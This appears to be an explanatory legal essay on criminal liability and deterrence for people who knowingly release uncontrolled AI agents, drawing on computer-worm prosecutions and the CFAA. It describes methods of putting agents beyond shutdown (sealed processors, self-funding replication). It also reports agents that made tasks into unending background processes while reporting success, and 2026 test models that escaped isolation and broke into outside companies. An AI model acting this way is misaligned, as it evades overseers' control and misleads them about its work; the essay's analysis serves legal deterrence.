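# Legal deterrence and liability for knowingly releasing uncontrolled AI agents

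## Who releases uncontrolled AI agents and how the law might stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. Most agents are run by someone who checks on them at least occasionally and can switch them off. An uncontrolled agent is one that no one supervises and no one can reliably stop. Some people start such agents knowingly.

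Courts cannot usefully punish an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and criminal law does not recognize it as having a mind. Jailing the person who started the agent does not stop it, and a court order to shut it down achieves little if that person has no means of doing so. Much of what the law can do must therefore happen before the launch, through general deterrence, which means discouraging people from an act by the prospect of punishment.

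### What counts as a release

A releaser is a person who knowingly starts an uncontrolled agent. Releasers are one kind of operator, the person or company that configures and runs an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make live agents misbehave. It defines an agent's owner partly by the authority he retains "to modify or revoke its permissions". A releaser starts an agent knowing that he has given up this authority or made it ineffective.

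A person can give up control of an AI agent crudely, by throwing away the passwords to the rented server it runs on. A more thorough method, described in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), is to run the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor. The agent generates its own cryptographic keys there, so even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or look inside. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which an agent that earns more than it spends on computing could rent more servers and copy itself onto them. The line of copies survives as long as new ones start faster than anyone shuts the old ones down. The paper calls the result "launch-and-detach".

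People can lose control of an agent by degrees, though. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that pays its own bills but runs on a single host is still easy to shut down, because the host can close its account. This stops working only when the agent copies itself.

Some agents are already built to fund and replicate themselves. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and breed successors. Conway Research has published Automaton, open-source software for an agent that, according to COAI Research's *Position*, is meant to earn the money it needs to run and replicate without a human. It is less clear whether such agents can support themselves for long. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a benchmark on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance jobs, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more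 than 2,000 blog posts. Agents have improved quickly since those measurements. An agent that cannot cover its costs honestly could still be harmful, as Hu and Fangting expect that whatever behaviour brings in money will persist in an unsupervised agent.

Accidental escape differs from knowing release. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from recent incidents in which agents reportedly escaped containment "unintentionally" and gained unauthorized access to other systems. In those incidents, someone meant to keep control and failed. Control is also lost unintentionally when an owner dies or loses his keys while the agent keeps running, the case that most concerns Hu and Fangting. Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. An owner who loses control later may have done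 neither, whereas someone who knowingly releases an uncontrolled agent clearly acts by launching it.

Planned crimes are at the other end of the range. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which is based mostly on English law, Krook (2026) finds such cases straightforward because the user chose the crime and used the agent to commit it. They differ from cases of releasing an uncontrolled agent, where the releaser may not have chosen any crime.

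### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a man with $50,000 in assets rents servers and installs an agent built on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He tells it to earn money and keep running, knowing he has no way to stop it. He expects to gain $20,000. The agent breaks into 400 business computers and does $5,000 of damage to each, $2 million in all.

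Krook imagines a milder case, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that this user is not criminally liable because he intended no crime. The man with the servers also intended no crime, but he knew from the start that if the agent committed one, nobody would be there to notice or interfere. Much of the legal argument is about how far that knowledge can substitute for intent.

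### Who does it, and who else might answer for it

Careless experimenters want to see what happens. They may end up releasing an agent without much thought, because agents can keep running after the task they were given. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, some agents turned brief requests into permanent background processes with no end condition, then reported success. A hobbyist who doesn't know this has happened is not a releaser, but becomes one by seeing it happen and then starting another agent with no means of stopping it.

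Profit-seekers are probably the easiest to understand. Hu and Fangting give earning money as a "mundane reason" for putting agents on infrastructure that no one can shut down. But a creator who wants income has a reason not to release agents completely, because he needs a way to receive the money. Qu and colleagues compare several arrangements. If all the copies draw on a wallet shared with their creator, he can collect the proceeds, but he can also cut off the agents' funds by emptying it. If each copy keeps its own wallet and passes on a share of the surplus, he keeps an income but loses most of his control. They expect arrangements that pay the creator to appear before fully independent ones. Investigators can also follow the payments to the creator.

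Provocateurs want attention. Burgess writes that wilful negligence "has certainly been observed in some early AI stunts", and the best-known stunt is probably ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous programmer told in 2023 to destroy humanity. Ideologues act on a belief, such as that capable software should run free of human owners. Sigil, the creator of Automaton, expresses some of this outlook in the project's documentation, promising "No human operator required" and complaining that people have built thinking minds but "have not let them act for themselves". Publishing such software is different from releasing an agent, and the quoted lines don't express a wish for harm. Some ideologues, however, might tolerate harm for the sake of their beliefs, or even welcome it.

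Any of these people may also be anonymous. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that owners will deliberately hide their control of an agent behind shell companies or decentralised networks. Krook points out that when nobody can identify the user, the user's instructions are usually missing too, so a court cannot tell whether the agent followed them.

The developer who built the agent software, the publisher who put the model's parameters online and the host who rented out the servers also contributed to the $2 million of damage, but they are hard to prosecute. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a person is generally guilty of helping a crime only if their purpose was for it to succeed, and that knowing about possible misuse is not enough. It contrasts two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising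 site, edited prostitution adverts to help customers evade detection, and several of its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. The delivery company FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings but treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Supplying a general-purpose model or renting out a server looks much more like what FedEx did. However, the host has a customer account and can cut off the machines, whereas the publisher may never have dealt with the releaser and cannot recall his copy of the model.

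### What the releaser intended, knew or ignored

Most crimes require proof of a mental state, or mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states by culpability. Strict liability, which requires no mental state, ranks below all four.

| Standard | What it requires | Applied to the man in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (intent) | The result is his conscious object | He wanted the break-ins |
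| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He was all but sure the agent would break in |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | He saw a serious risk of break-ins and launched anyway |
| Negligence | He should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | He never thought about break-ins, but any reasonable person would have |
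| Strict liability | He did the prohibited act or caused the harm | The agent was his and it did the damage |

The code applies the required mental state to each element of an offence separately. The man knew that he could not stop the agent, but that does not mean he knew it would break into computers, so an offence that requires intent or knowledge as to the break-in may not cover him. If he had told the agent to hack only if honest work failed, the condition would not protect him, because a conditional purpose generally still counts as purpose. If he had run the same agent before and watched it break into computers, prosecutors could argue that he knew it would do so again.

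On the facts given, recklessness fits best. The code also makes recklessness sufficient when the definition of an offence names no mental state. The nearest analogy in Just Security's guide is the case of Marjorie Knoller of California, who, like someone who knowingly releases an uncontrolled agent, went ahead despite knowing that she lacked control. She admitted that she was not strong enough to control her two large, aggressive dogs, but she walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. After the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, the state's Supreme Court held that the necessary malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

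But Knoller's dogs had been involved in about thirty earlier incidents, and she had been warned about them repeatedly. The man may never have seen his agent do anything wrong, and knowing that agents in general sometimes misbehave is much weaker evidence. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tanks, although prosecutors argued that executives knew of the defect. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. That driver was at least in a position to intervene. Someone who releases an uncontrolled agent deliberately leaves no one in that position, which ought to count against him, though these cases do not settle the point.

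Krook recounts that an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being prompted to. As more such reports circulate, anyone who releases an uncontrolled agent will find it harder to claim that they saw no risk, and it will be easier to show that they should have seen one.

Strict liability would avoid the inquiry. It is rare for serious crimes, and the code allows it mainly for minor violations and for statutes whose text plainly imposes it. Krook suggests a new law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which would make a user who lets an agent loose "into the wild" liable in the same way as the keeper of a dangerous animal. Krook concedes that foreseeability may still matter, since the user would have to know that the agent was dangerous. That objection is stronger for ordinary users than for releasers, who at least know that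 they are giving up control.

Krook finds clear criminal liability in only one of 20 combinations of party and scenario, and no criminal liability in nine. This tally overstates the gap in liability because five of those nine involve the AI agent itself, which no current law could convict.

### Criminal and civil law

Criminal law punishes conduct that society considers blameworthy. The state brings the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalties include fines and prison. Civil law exists mainly to compensate people who have been harmed. They bring the case themselves and usually need to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. The usual remedy is money. Civil negligence is also easier to establish than criminal negligence, because it requires only a lack of reasonable care, not a gross failure.

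The 400 businesses would have an easier case to prove than prosecutors would, but they would recover little. If they all won and divided everything the man owns, each would get $125 towards a loss of $5,000, before paying any lawyers. He could be imprisoned however little he owns, but prosecutors would have to meet the higher standard of proof and, for most offences, prove that he had the required mental state.

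### When a penalty deters

The usual way to think about whether a penalty will deter comes from the economist Gary Becker. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, dates the modern economic analysis of crime to an article that Becker published in 1968. In that essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person offends if he expects more benefit from the offence than from spending his time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected benefit as

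EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value that the offender puts on each outcome. For somebody indifferent to risk, U can simply be the amount of money. Writing G for the gain and S for the cost of the punishment to him, the expression then reduces to G − p × S. If his alternative is to do nothing and gain nothing, he offends when

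G > p × S.

The loss from a prison term is the offender's lost earnings plus the value he places on his freedom and comforts, so the same sentence is a far greater loss for some people than for others. Suppose the man in the example values the prison term he would face at a loss of $500,000. His gain is $20,000, so the chance of punishment must exceed 4% (20,000 / 500,000) to deter him. If the most he could lose were his $50,000 in assets, it would have to exceed 40%.

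The $2 million of damage affects the man's decision only to the extent that it raises the sentence or makes the police try harder. Becker counts "psychic" income as well as money in the gain, so it would take a 20% chance of the same prison term to deter a provocateur who would enjoy the notoriety as much as $100,000. Someone who likes risk would still release the agent at a 4% chance, while a lower chance would deter someone who dislikes risk. The probability p has to be the releaser's own estimate, which may be zero for a careless experimenter who has never thought about prosecution.

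The threat of punishment deters a releaser only if the law covers the act, he can be found, and the penalty matters to him. The first two conditions affect p, and the third affects S. If there were only an even chance that a court would treat the release as a crime, the authorities would have to catch the releaser and bring him to trial more than 8% of the time to exceed the 4% threshold. Because p and S are multiplied, a longer sentence does nothing to deter a releaser who is sure that nobody will trace him, and better tracing does little to deter one who has nothing he minds losing.

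## How courts punished the authors of computer worms

The closest precedent for someone who releases an uncontrolled agent is a programmer who wrote a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit distinguished worms from viruses, which also spread but attach themselves to the operating system of each computer they enter. Many people use the two words loosely, and the difference has had little effect on how courts treat the programmers.

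A worm resembles an uncontrolled AI agent in that its author releases it on purpose and usually cannot call it back. The copies run on strangers' machines, and the damage depends on how fast they spread, which the author may badly misjudge. But a worm carries out only the steps its author wrote, so an author who included a password-guessing routine cannot plausibly deny that he meant the worm to break in. An AI agent may break in without anyone having told it to. Some authors can also control their worms after release, which makes those worms less like an uncontrolled agent.

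### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a worm to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. It could enter a computer through a bug in a program that handled email (SEND MAIL), through a bug in a program that gave out limited information about a computer's users (the "finger demon"), through a feature that let a user of one computer onto another without a password, or by guessing passwords.

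Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He designed it to use little computing time and to check each computer for an existing copy before installing another, because a build-up of copies would slow the machine and eventually crash it. But he worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. An infected computer that the worm checked 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies.

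Morris had underestimated how often these checks would happen. He had also designed the worm to stop running whenever someone shut the computer down, but people typically did that only once every week or two, far too seldom given how fast the worm was spreading.

Robert Tappan Morris released his worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, about 6,000 of them by a common estimate. Dealing with the worm cost each installation from an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

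Morris tried to limit the worm's harm and then to stop it, which someone indifferent to the outcome would not do. But his one-in-seven rule, which caused much of the trouble, was meant to keep others from stopping the worm. Someone who hardens an AI agent against shutdown takes a similar risk.

### Why it did not matter that Morris meant no damage

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. The 1986 provision then in force applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, as well as computers in different states used in the same crime.

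On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. Congress's records gave him some support. A Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. The government relied partly on a comma between the access and damage phrases, but the judges did not consider it decisive.

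The judges gave more weight to how the text had changed. The 1984 version had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it applied only to the access. Morris pointed out that other offences in the statute specified a mental state for each element because the required mental states differed. This was plausible, but it didn't explain why the 1984 version of his own offence had used the same one twice. Congress had also mainly worried about people who access someone else's files by accident, and requiring intentional access is enough to protect them. The judges concluded that the government had to prove intent only for the access.

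Morris also argued that he had not accessed the computers "without authorization", and had at most exceeded the access he was allowed. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and was entitled to email other computers on the network and look up their users. The judges replied that he had not used the email program or the lookup program for anything like its intended function, and had instead found holes that gave him "a special and unauthorized access route into other computers". The worm could also guess passwords on computers where he had no account.

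The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. According to estimates in the case, the worst-affected installation spent more than five times the fine dealing with the worm.

In effect, the ruling made Morris strictly liable for the damage once prosecutors had proved that he meant to get into the computers. Under the same rule, the man in the running example could not defend himself by saying he never expected $2 million of damage. But prosecutors would still have to prove that he intended the break-ins. They could easily prove this about Morris because he had programmed the worm to break in.

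### How Congress rewrote the damage provision

The Supreme Court declined to hear Morris's case. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated*, a 1994 article in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, argued that this refusal "sent a message of deterrence" to people who might write malicious software, but that existing laws lacked the specificity and authority to police such programs.

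*Public Law 103-322* (1994) rewrote the provision in the same year, dropping the requirement of unauthorized access and defining the offence as sending code. Anyone who knowingly caused a program to be sent to a computer committed a felony if he intended it to do damage. If he acted "with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of damage, he committed a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. In both cases, the harmful part of the program had to arrive without the permission of whoever was responsible for the receiving computer, and it had to cause at least $1,000 of loss or affect someone's medical care.

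The law journal survey *Computer related crimes* observed that the new offence might help prosecutors reach people who spread viruses recklessly, whose acts would not have counted as intentional under the 1986 law. This version of the damage provision also comes closest to describing the reckless release of an AI agent, because prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendant meant to enter anyone's computer. They did have to prove that he knowingly caused the transmission. The man in the example knowingly installed an agent on servers he had rented, but he could have argued that he did not know about whatever it later sent to the 400 businesses.

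The reckless transmission offence lasted only two years. Because liability under the 1994 text did not depend on trespass, a hacker who broke into a computer and damaged it through mere carelessness committed no crime under this provision. But it could arguably have covered an office worker who copied a file from a floppy disk without first scanning it for viruses.

In 1996 Congress combined the two approaches. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) that people with permission to use a computer should be criminally liable only for damage they intend. Outsiders who break in should be liable for any damage they cause, because "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Without this rule, the committee argued, hackers could break into computers knowing that even serious damage would not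 be a crime unless they had been at least reckless.

| Version | Mental state required for the damage | Intentional unauthorized access required? | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | Yes | 5 years |
| 1994 | Intent | No | 5 years |
| 1994 | Recklessness | No | 1 year |
| 1996 | Intent | No | 5 years |
| 1996 | Recklessness | Yes | 5 years |
| 1996 | None | Yes | 1 year |

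The 1996 act made reckless damage a felony, but only for people who had intentionally broken in. It also extended the provision to any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, and therefore ordinary machines on the internet. The act raised the financial threshold to $5,000 but allowed physical injury or a threat to public health or safety to count instead.

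Later amendments changed the law's reach and penalties more than this structure. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act made clear that the law covered computers abroad if their use affected American commerce or communications. By 2007, when prosecutors were using the U.S. Department of Justice's manual *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, the maximum for a first offence of intentional damage had doubled to ten years, while the other two maximums were unchanged. Congress amended the statute again in 2008, but none of these changes restored the 1994 offence of recklessly transmitting harmful code without any break-in.

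### Later cases

Few of the best-known worm authors after Morris went to prison. Of the programs in the table, Mirai took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. NotPetya entered through Ukrainian accounting software, spread to companies around the world, and permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached.

| Program and author | Harm | Motive | How the author was found | Charge | Penalty |
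|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999), David Smith | More than a million computers; over $80 million | Unclear | Tip from America Online | Spreading a virus with intent to cause damage | 20 months in prison, $5,000 fine, 100 hours of community service |
| ILOVEYOU (2000), Onel de Guzman | Estimates in the billions of dollars | Stealing passwords to get free internet access, by his later account | Traced through internet providers to a flat in Manila | Theft and misuse of access devices | None; prosecutors dropped the case |
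| Anna Kournikova (2001), Jan de Wit | Hundreds of thousands of computers; $166,000 at 55 firms | Showing that email users were careless | Turned himself in | Spreading data with intent to cause damage | 150 hours of community service |
| Blaster variant (2003), Jeffrey Parson | More than 48,000 computers; $1.2 million | Unclear, but he aimed it at a Microsoft website | Microsoft helped to identify him | Intentionally damaging a protected computer | 18 months in prison, 100 hours of community service |
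| Sasser (2004), Sven Jaschan | Up to 18 million computers | Recognition | Informants who wanted a reward | Computer sabotage and data manipulation | 21 months, suspended; 30 hours of community service |
| Mirai (2016), Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman | Hundreds of thousands of devices | Money and attacks on rivals | FBI investigation; a journalist had already named Jha | Conspiracy to violate the CFAA | For each, five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution |
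| NotPetya (2017), six Russian military intelligence officers | Nearly $1 billion at three victims alone | State attack on Ukraine | Investigations by several governments | Conspiracy, computer damage, wire fraud and identity theft | None; no arrests |

Mirai and Parson's worm are weaker precedents for an uncontrolled agent than they appear to be in the table. The men behind Mirai directed the devices they had captured. Parson had added a mechanism that gave him complete access to certain infected computers, according to prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005). Melissa and the Kournikova worm are closer precedents because they spread by emailing themselves to people in each victim's address book, without further action from their creators.

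Few of these defendants acted for money. Morris wanted to make a point about security. De Wit said he was testing a claim that email users had learned nothing from ILOVEYOU the year before, according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial*. Tech Monitor reported that the German court found Jaschan had acted out of a need for recognition, not for commercial gain. *It's Virus Season Again* reports that several virus writers told an interviewer in the early 1990s that they wrote viruses for the thrill and to get their names known, and that any damage they caused was "just too bad".

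The authors did not need much skill either. Parson modified an existing worm, and de Wit used a free toolkit. Lambers notes in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus* (2001) that anyone could get the toolkit on the internet. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and ready-made agent software can likewise do far more harm than he could have devised himself.

### Why the sentences were light

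Smith's case shows how a serious charge can end in a modest sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) reports that he acknowledged more than $80 million of damage in his plea agreement. The sentencing guidelines gave a range of 46 to 57 months. According to the department's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), the judge sentenced him to 20 months because he had helped with other investigations. He served his federal and state sentences at the same time. The judge still said that prison was necessary to deter others, The Irish Times reported in *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*.

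The men behind Mirai also avoided prison in their federal case in Alaska because they had given the FBI extensive help. But a court in New Jersey ordered one of them, Jha, to pay $8.6 million for separate attacks on Rutgers University.

Youth was the other main reason for leniency. Parson had released his worm three weeks after his 18th birthday, and his judge also cited his history of mental illness and his parents' failure to supervise him. Virus Bulletin's *Minimum sentence for Blaster author* (2005) reports that his plea bargain allowed for 18 to 37 months and that prosecutors had asked for the maximum. SC Magazine's *Blaster writer won’t have to pay restitution* describes an agreement, which still needed the judge's signature, for him to do 225 more hours of community service instead of paying the $500,000 he might have owed Microsoft.

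Jaschan received an even lighter punishment, a suspended sentence. Virus Bulletin's *Jaschan walks free* (2005) attributes this largely to his age at the time of the crime. An adult could have received five years. His worm infected many more computers than Parson's, and the two were almost the same age.

Courts may also doubt the damage figures, with some reason. In the Kournikova case, the FBI supplied reports of $166,000 in losses from 55 firms, an average of about $3,000 each. The Dutch court felt that the FBI had not given enough detail, according to The Register's *Kournikova virus author loses appeal*, and it also gave de Wit credit for surrendering and for having no previous convictions. Figures for other cases vary widely. The Irish Times put the damage from Melissa at an estimated $1.2 billion, 15 times the amount in Smith's plea agreement. For Sasser, the German broadcaster DW reported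 up to 18 million infected computers, while ABC News, in *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced*, reported hundreds of thousands. The penalties look small compared with even the lower figures, though nobody can measure the gap precisely.

Harm to identifiable victims may count for more. In 2006 a judge sentenced Christopher Maxwell to 37 months in prison, about twice Parson's sentence, for running a network of hijacked computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for “Botnet” Attack That Impacted Millions* (2006) names a Seattle hospital and the Department of Defense among the victims who testified at his sentencing. Maxwell was also older than Parson, at 21, and ran his network himself, so the harm to the hospital may not explain the whole difference between their sentences.

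Light sentences weaken deterrence because they reduce S, the offender's loss from punishment. Suppose the man in the running example expected to receive Morris's sentence and valued the fine, unpaid work and supervision as a total loss of $40,000. He still expects to gain $20,000, so his chance of punishment would have to exceed 50% to deter him. The threshold was 4% for the prison term, which he valued as a loss of $500,000.

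### Proving what the author intended

After Morris, the American prosecutors in these cases charged the authors with intentional damage and did not have to rely on recklessness. Smith and Parson both pleaded guilty to intentional offences, so neither case established what prosecutors would have to prove against a worm author who denied intending harm.

De Wit denied intending damage, which was an element of the offence, and told the Dutch court that he had posted the virus "without thinking". The judge answered that he was no layman. He worked in a computer shop and, by his own count, had collected about 7,200 viruses, so he "must have been very aware of the consequences". An appeals court upheld his sentence.

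The Dutch court thus inferred a guilty mind from what someone with de Wit's knowledge must have foreseen. Prosecutors could make a similar argument about an experienced AI engineer who releases an agent and then claims not to have considered that it might break into computers. The argument would be weaker than it was against de Wit, because spreading was the whole function of his program. An agent told to earn money may do so honestly, and even an expert might not know whether it will.

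### How investigators found them

Investigators identified several of the authors with outside help. Smith had posted Melissa to an internet discussion group using a stolen America Online account and his own account at a local internet provider. Police arrested him six days after the virus appeared, following a tip from America Online. Parson's online alias was "teekid", according to BetaNews' *Blaster Author Sentenced to 18 Months* (2005), and his worm became known as the "teekids" variant. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested for Developing and Releasing B Variant* (2003), prosecutors credited Microsoft with helping them identify him quickly.

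Jaschan's friends reported him, and German police arrested him within days of the Sasser outbreak. Microsoft had announced a reward programme for information about virus authors in November 2003. Redmond Channel Partner's *Sasser Saga Ends with Conviction of German Teen* (2005) reports that the company paid $250,000, which two informants shared. Such a reward works only if somebody else knows who the author is, so it is a greater threat to people who want recognition than to someone who quietly releases an agent for profit.

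When the FBI arrested Parson for his variant of the Blaster worm, nobody had identified who wrote the original, according to Pinsent Masons' *Teenage MSBlaster suspect arrested*. This seems to contradict Christopher Christie, the federal prosecutor in New Jersey when Smith was sentenced, who said that virus writers "invariably" leave electronic fingerprints. The other person prosecuted over a worm that exploited the same flaw that month was younger than Parson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Juvenile Sentenced for Releasing Worm That Attacked Microsoft Web Site* (2005) describes how the 14-year-old used infected computers to shut down Microsoft's main site for about four hours.

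Court records over-represent authors who boasted, reused a nickname or confessed, because the more careful ones never reached court. *It's Virus Season Again* put the number of new viruses and variants in the early 1990s at about 100 a month, and Lambers wrote in 2001 that prosecutions of virus authors were rare in every country. Smith's arrest in under a week is therefore weak evidence of how likely a typical author was to be caught. Estimating that likelihood requires evidence about offenders who were never found, which prosecutions cannot provide.

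### Gaps between countries

Investigators traced the ILOVEYOU worm to Manila within days of its release in May 2000, but the Philippines had no law against releasing a worm. Prosecutors tried to use laws on theft and on access devices such as credit cards, then dropped the case in August. The Philippine Congress had passed a law against hacking and viruses in June, too late to apply to the release. The United States could not easily have tried the suspect, Onel de Guzman, either, because extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries.

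American prosecutors had a statute that applied to NotPetya and charged six Russian officers in October 2020, but they could not get custody of them because Russia does not extradite its citizens. The charges may stop the officers from travelling to countries that would hand them over, but are unlikely to deter someone who works for his government and stays at home.

Even where the law applied and the authorities could arrest the author, the maximum sentences differed. The Dutch maximum for de Wit's offence was four years, but he could not have received more than six months because prosecutors brought the case in a police court. Parson faced up to ten years in the United States. A person who releases an AI agent can do harm in all these countries at once, but the penalty he faces depends mainly on where the authorities can arrest him.

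## Whether hacking law covers letting an AI agent loose

The three damage offences that Congress settled on in 1996 are still in force, at 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), (B) and (C). Each requires an act, either sending code or getting into a computer, that results in damage.

| Offence | The act | Mental state required for the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intent | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
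| (B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| (C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | None | 1 year |

To get the higher maximum under (A) or (B), prosecutors must prove one of six listed harms. These are losses of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. The man in the running example caused two of these harms, because his agent did $2 million of damage to 400 computers. Even if it had done only $10 of damage to each, or $4,000 in all, he would still meet the ten-computer test. An agent that spreads at all will usually cause at least one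 of these harms.

Damage under the statute includes anything that corrupts data, programs or systems or makes them unavailable, such as deleting files or crashing a machine. Copying files without changing them probably does not count as damage, though a separate offence, § 1030(a)(2), covers obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Offence (C) also requires loss, meaning the victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of restoring the system and the revenue lost while it was down.

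The increases in the maximum sentence for injury and death apply only to (A). If the agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the maximum under (A) could rise to life imprisonment, but under (B) it would stay at five years for a first offence.

### Applying the three offences to the man in the example

Offence (A) requires prosecutors to prove that the man knowingly caused a transmission and that he intended the damage. He knowingly installed the agent on servers he had rented, with the host's permission, and the agent later sent the commands that did the harm. Prosecutors could argue that by starting the agent he knowingly caused the transmission of whatever it sent. But he only wanted money, and unless he had told the agent to attack computers, or wanted it to, (A) probably does not cover him.

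Offence (B) looks more promising because it requires only recklessness about the damage. The man knew that nobody would be watching the agent or able to stop it, and a jury could well find that he consciously took a serious and unjustified risk. But prosecutors would first have to prove that he intentionally accessed the businesses' computers without authorization.

He never touched those computers himself, but that may not matter much. The statute defines fourteen terms, but not "access." In Morris's case, the judges treated the worm's entry into other computers as Morris's own. Another federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if he had done it himself, and its text does not require the intermediary to be a person.

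A recent civil case points the same way. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with their consent, though Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The trial court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which was on hold during an appeal when the advisory appeared. The court focused on the access that continued after Amazon objected, and did not require proof that a human had directed each visit. But Perplexity knew which site its agent was visiting and that the owner objected. The man knew neither of these things about the 400 businesses when he launched his agent, and he could not have called it off if one of them had complained later.

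The word "intentionally" is the bigger obstacle. When the Senate Judiciary Committee proposed it in 1986, it explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective" and that merely causing it was not enough. The man's objective was to earn money. He was reckless about whether the agent would break into computers, and none of the three offences covers recklessness about access. Even offence (C), which requires no mental state for the damage, requires the access to be intentional.

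Someone who is reckless about both the break-in and the damage therefore seems to commit no offence under § 1030(a)(5). The short-lived 1994 offence of reckless transmission came closer to covering such a person. The present rule uses deliberate trespass to separate criminals from careless people. This worked for hackers, and also for worm writers, who had to program the trespass.

Other evidence could still show that the man intended access. He might have given the agent stolen passwords or software for exploiting security flaws, or written in a chat log that he hoped it would "find its own way in". Jurors can infer what someone intended from what he did. The defence is strongest for a person who gave a lawful instruction to general-purpose software and kept no records.

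Other crimes raise the same difficulty. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital's agent concludes that the hospital needs more revenue and starts billing the government with inflated codes. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison but requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully". Prosecutors would also have struggled to prove the man's state of mind if his agent had committed fraud instead of break-ins.

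### The break-ins of 2026

Lawyers began debating this gap in earnest after large AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an isolated test environment, connected to the outside only through one piece of third-party software. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) recount in *AI Gone Rogue* that the models found a flaw in that software on July 9 and used it to reach the internet. Two days later, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

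OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agents were responsible for the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had carried it out, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the agents were after information they needed to complete their task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured test environments.
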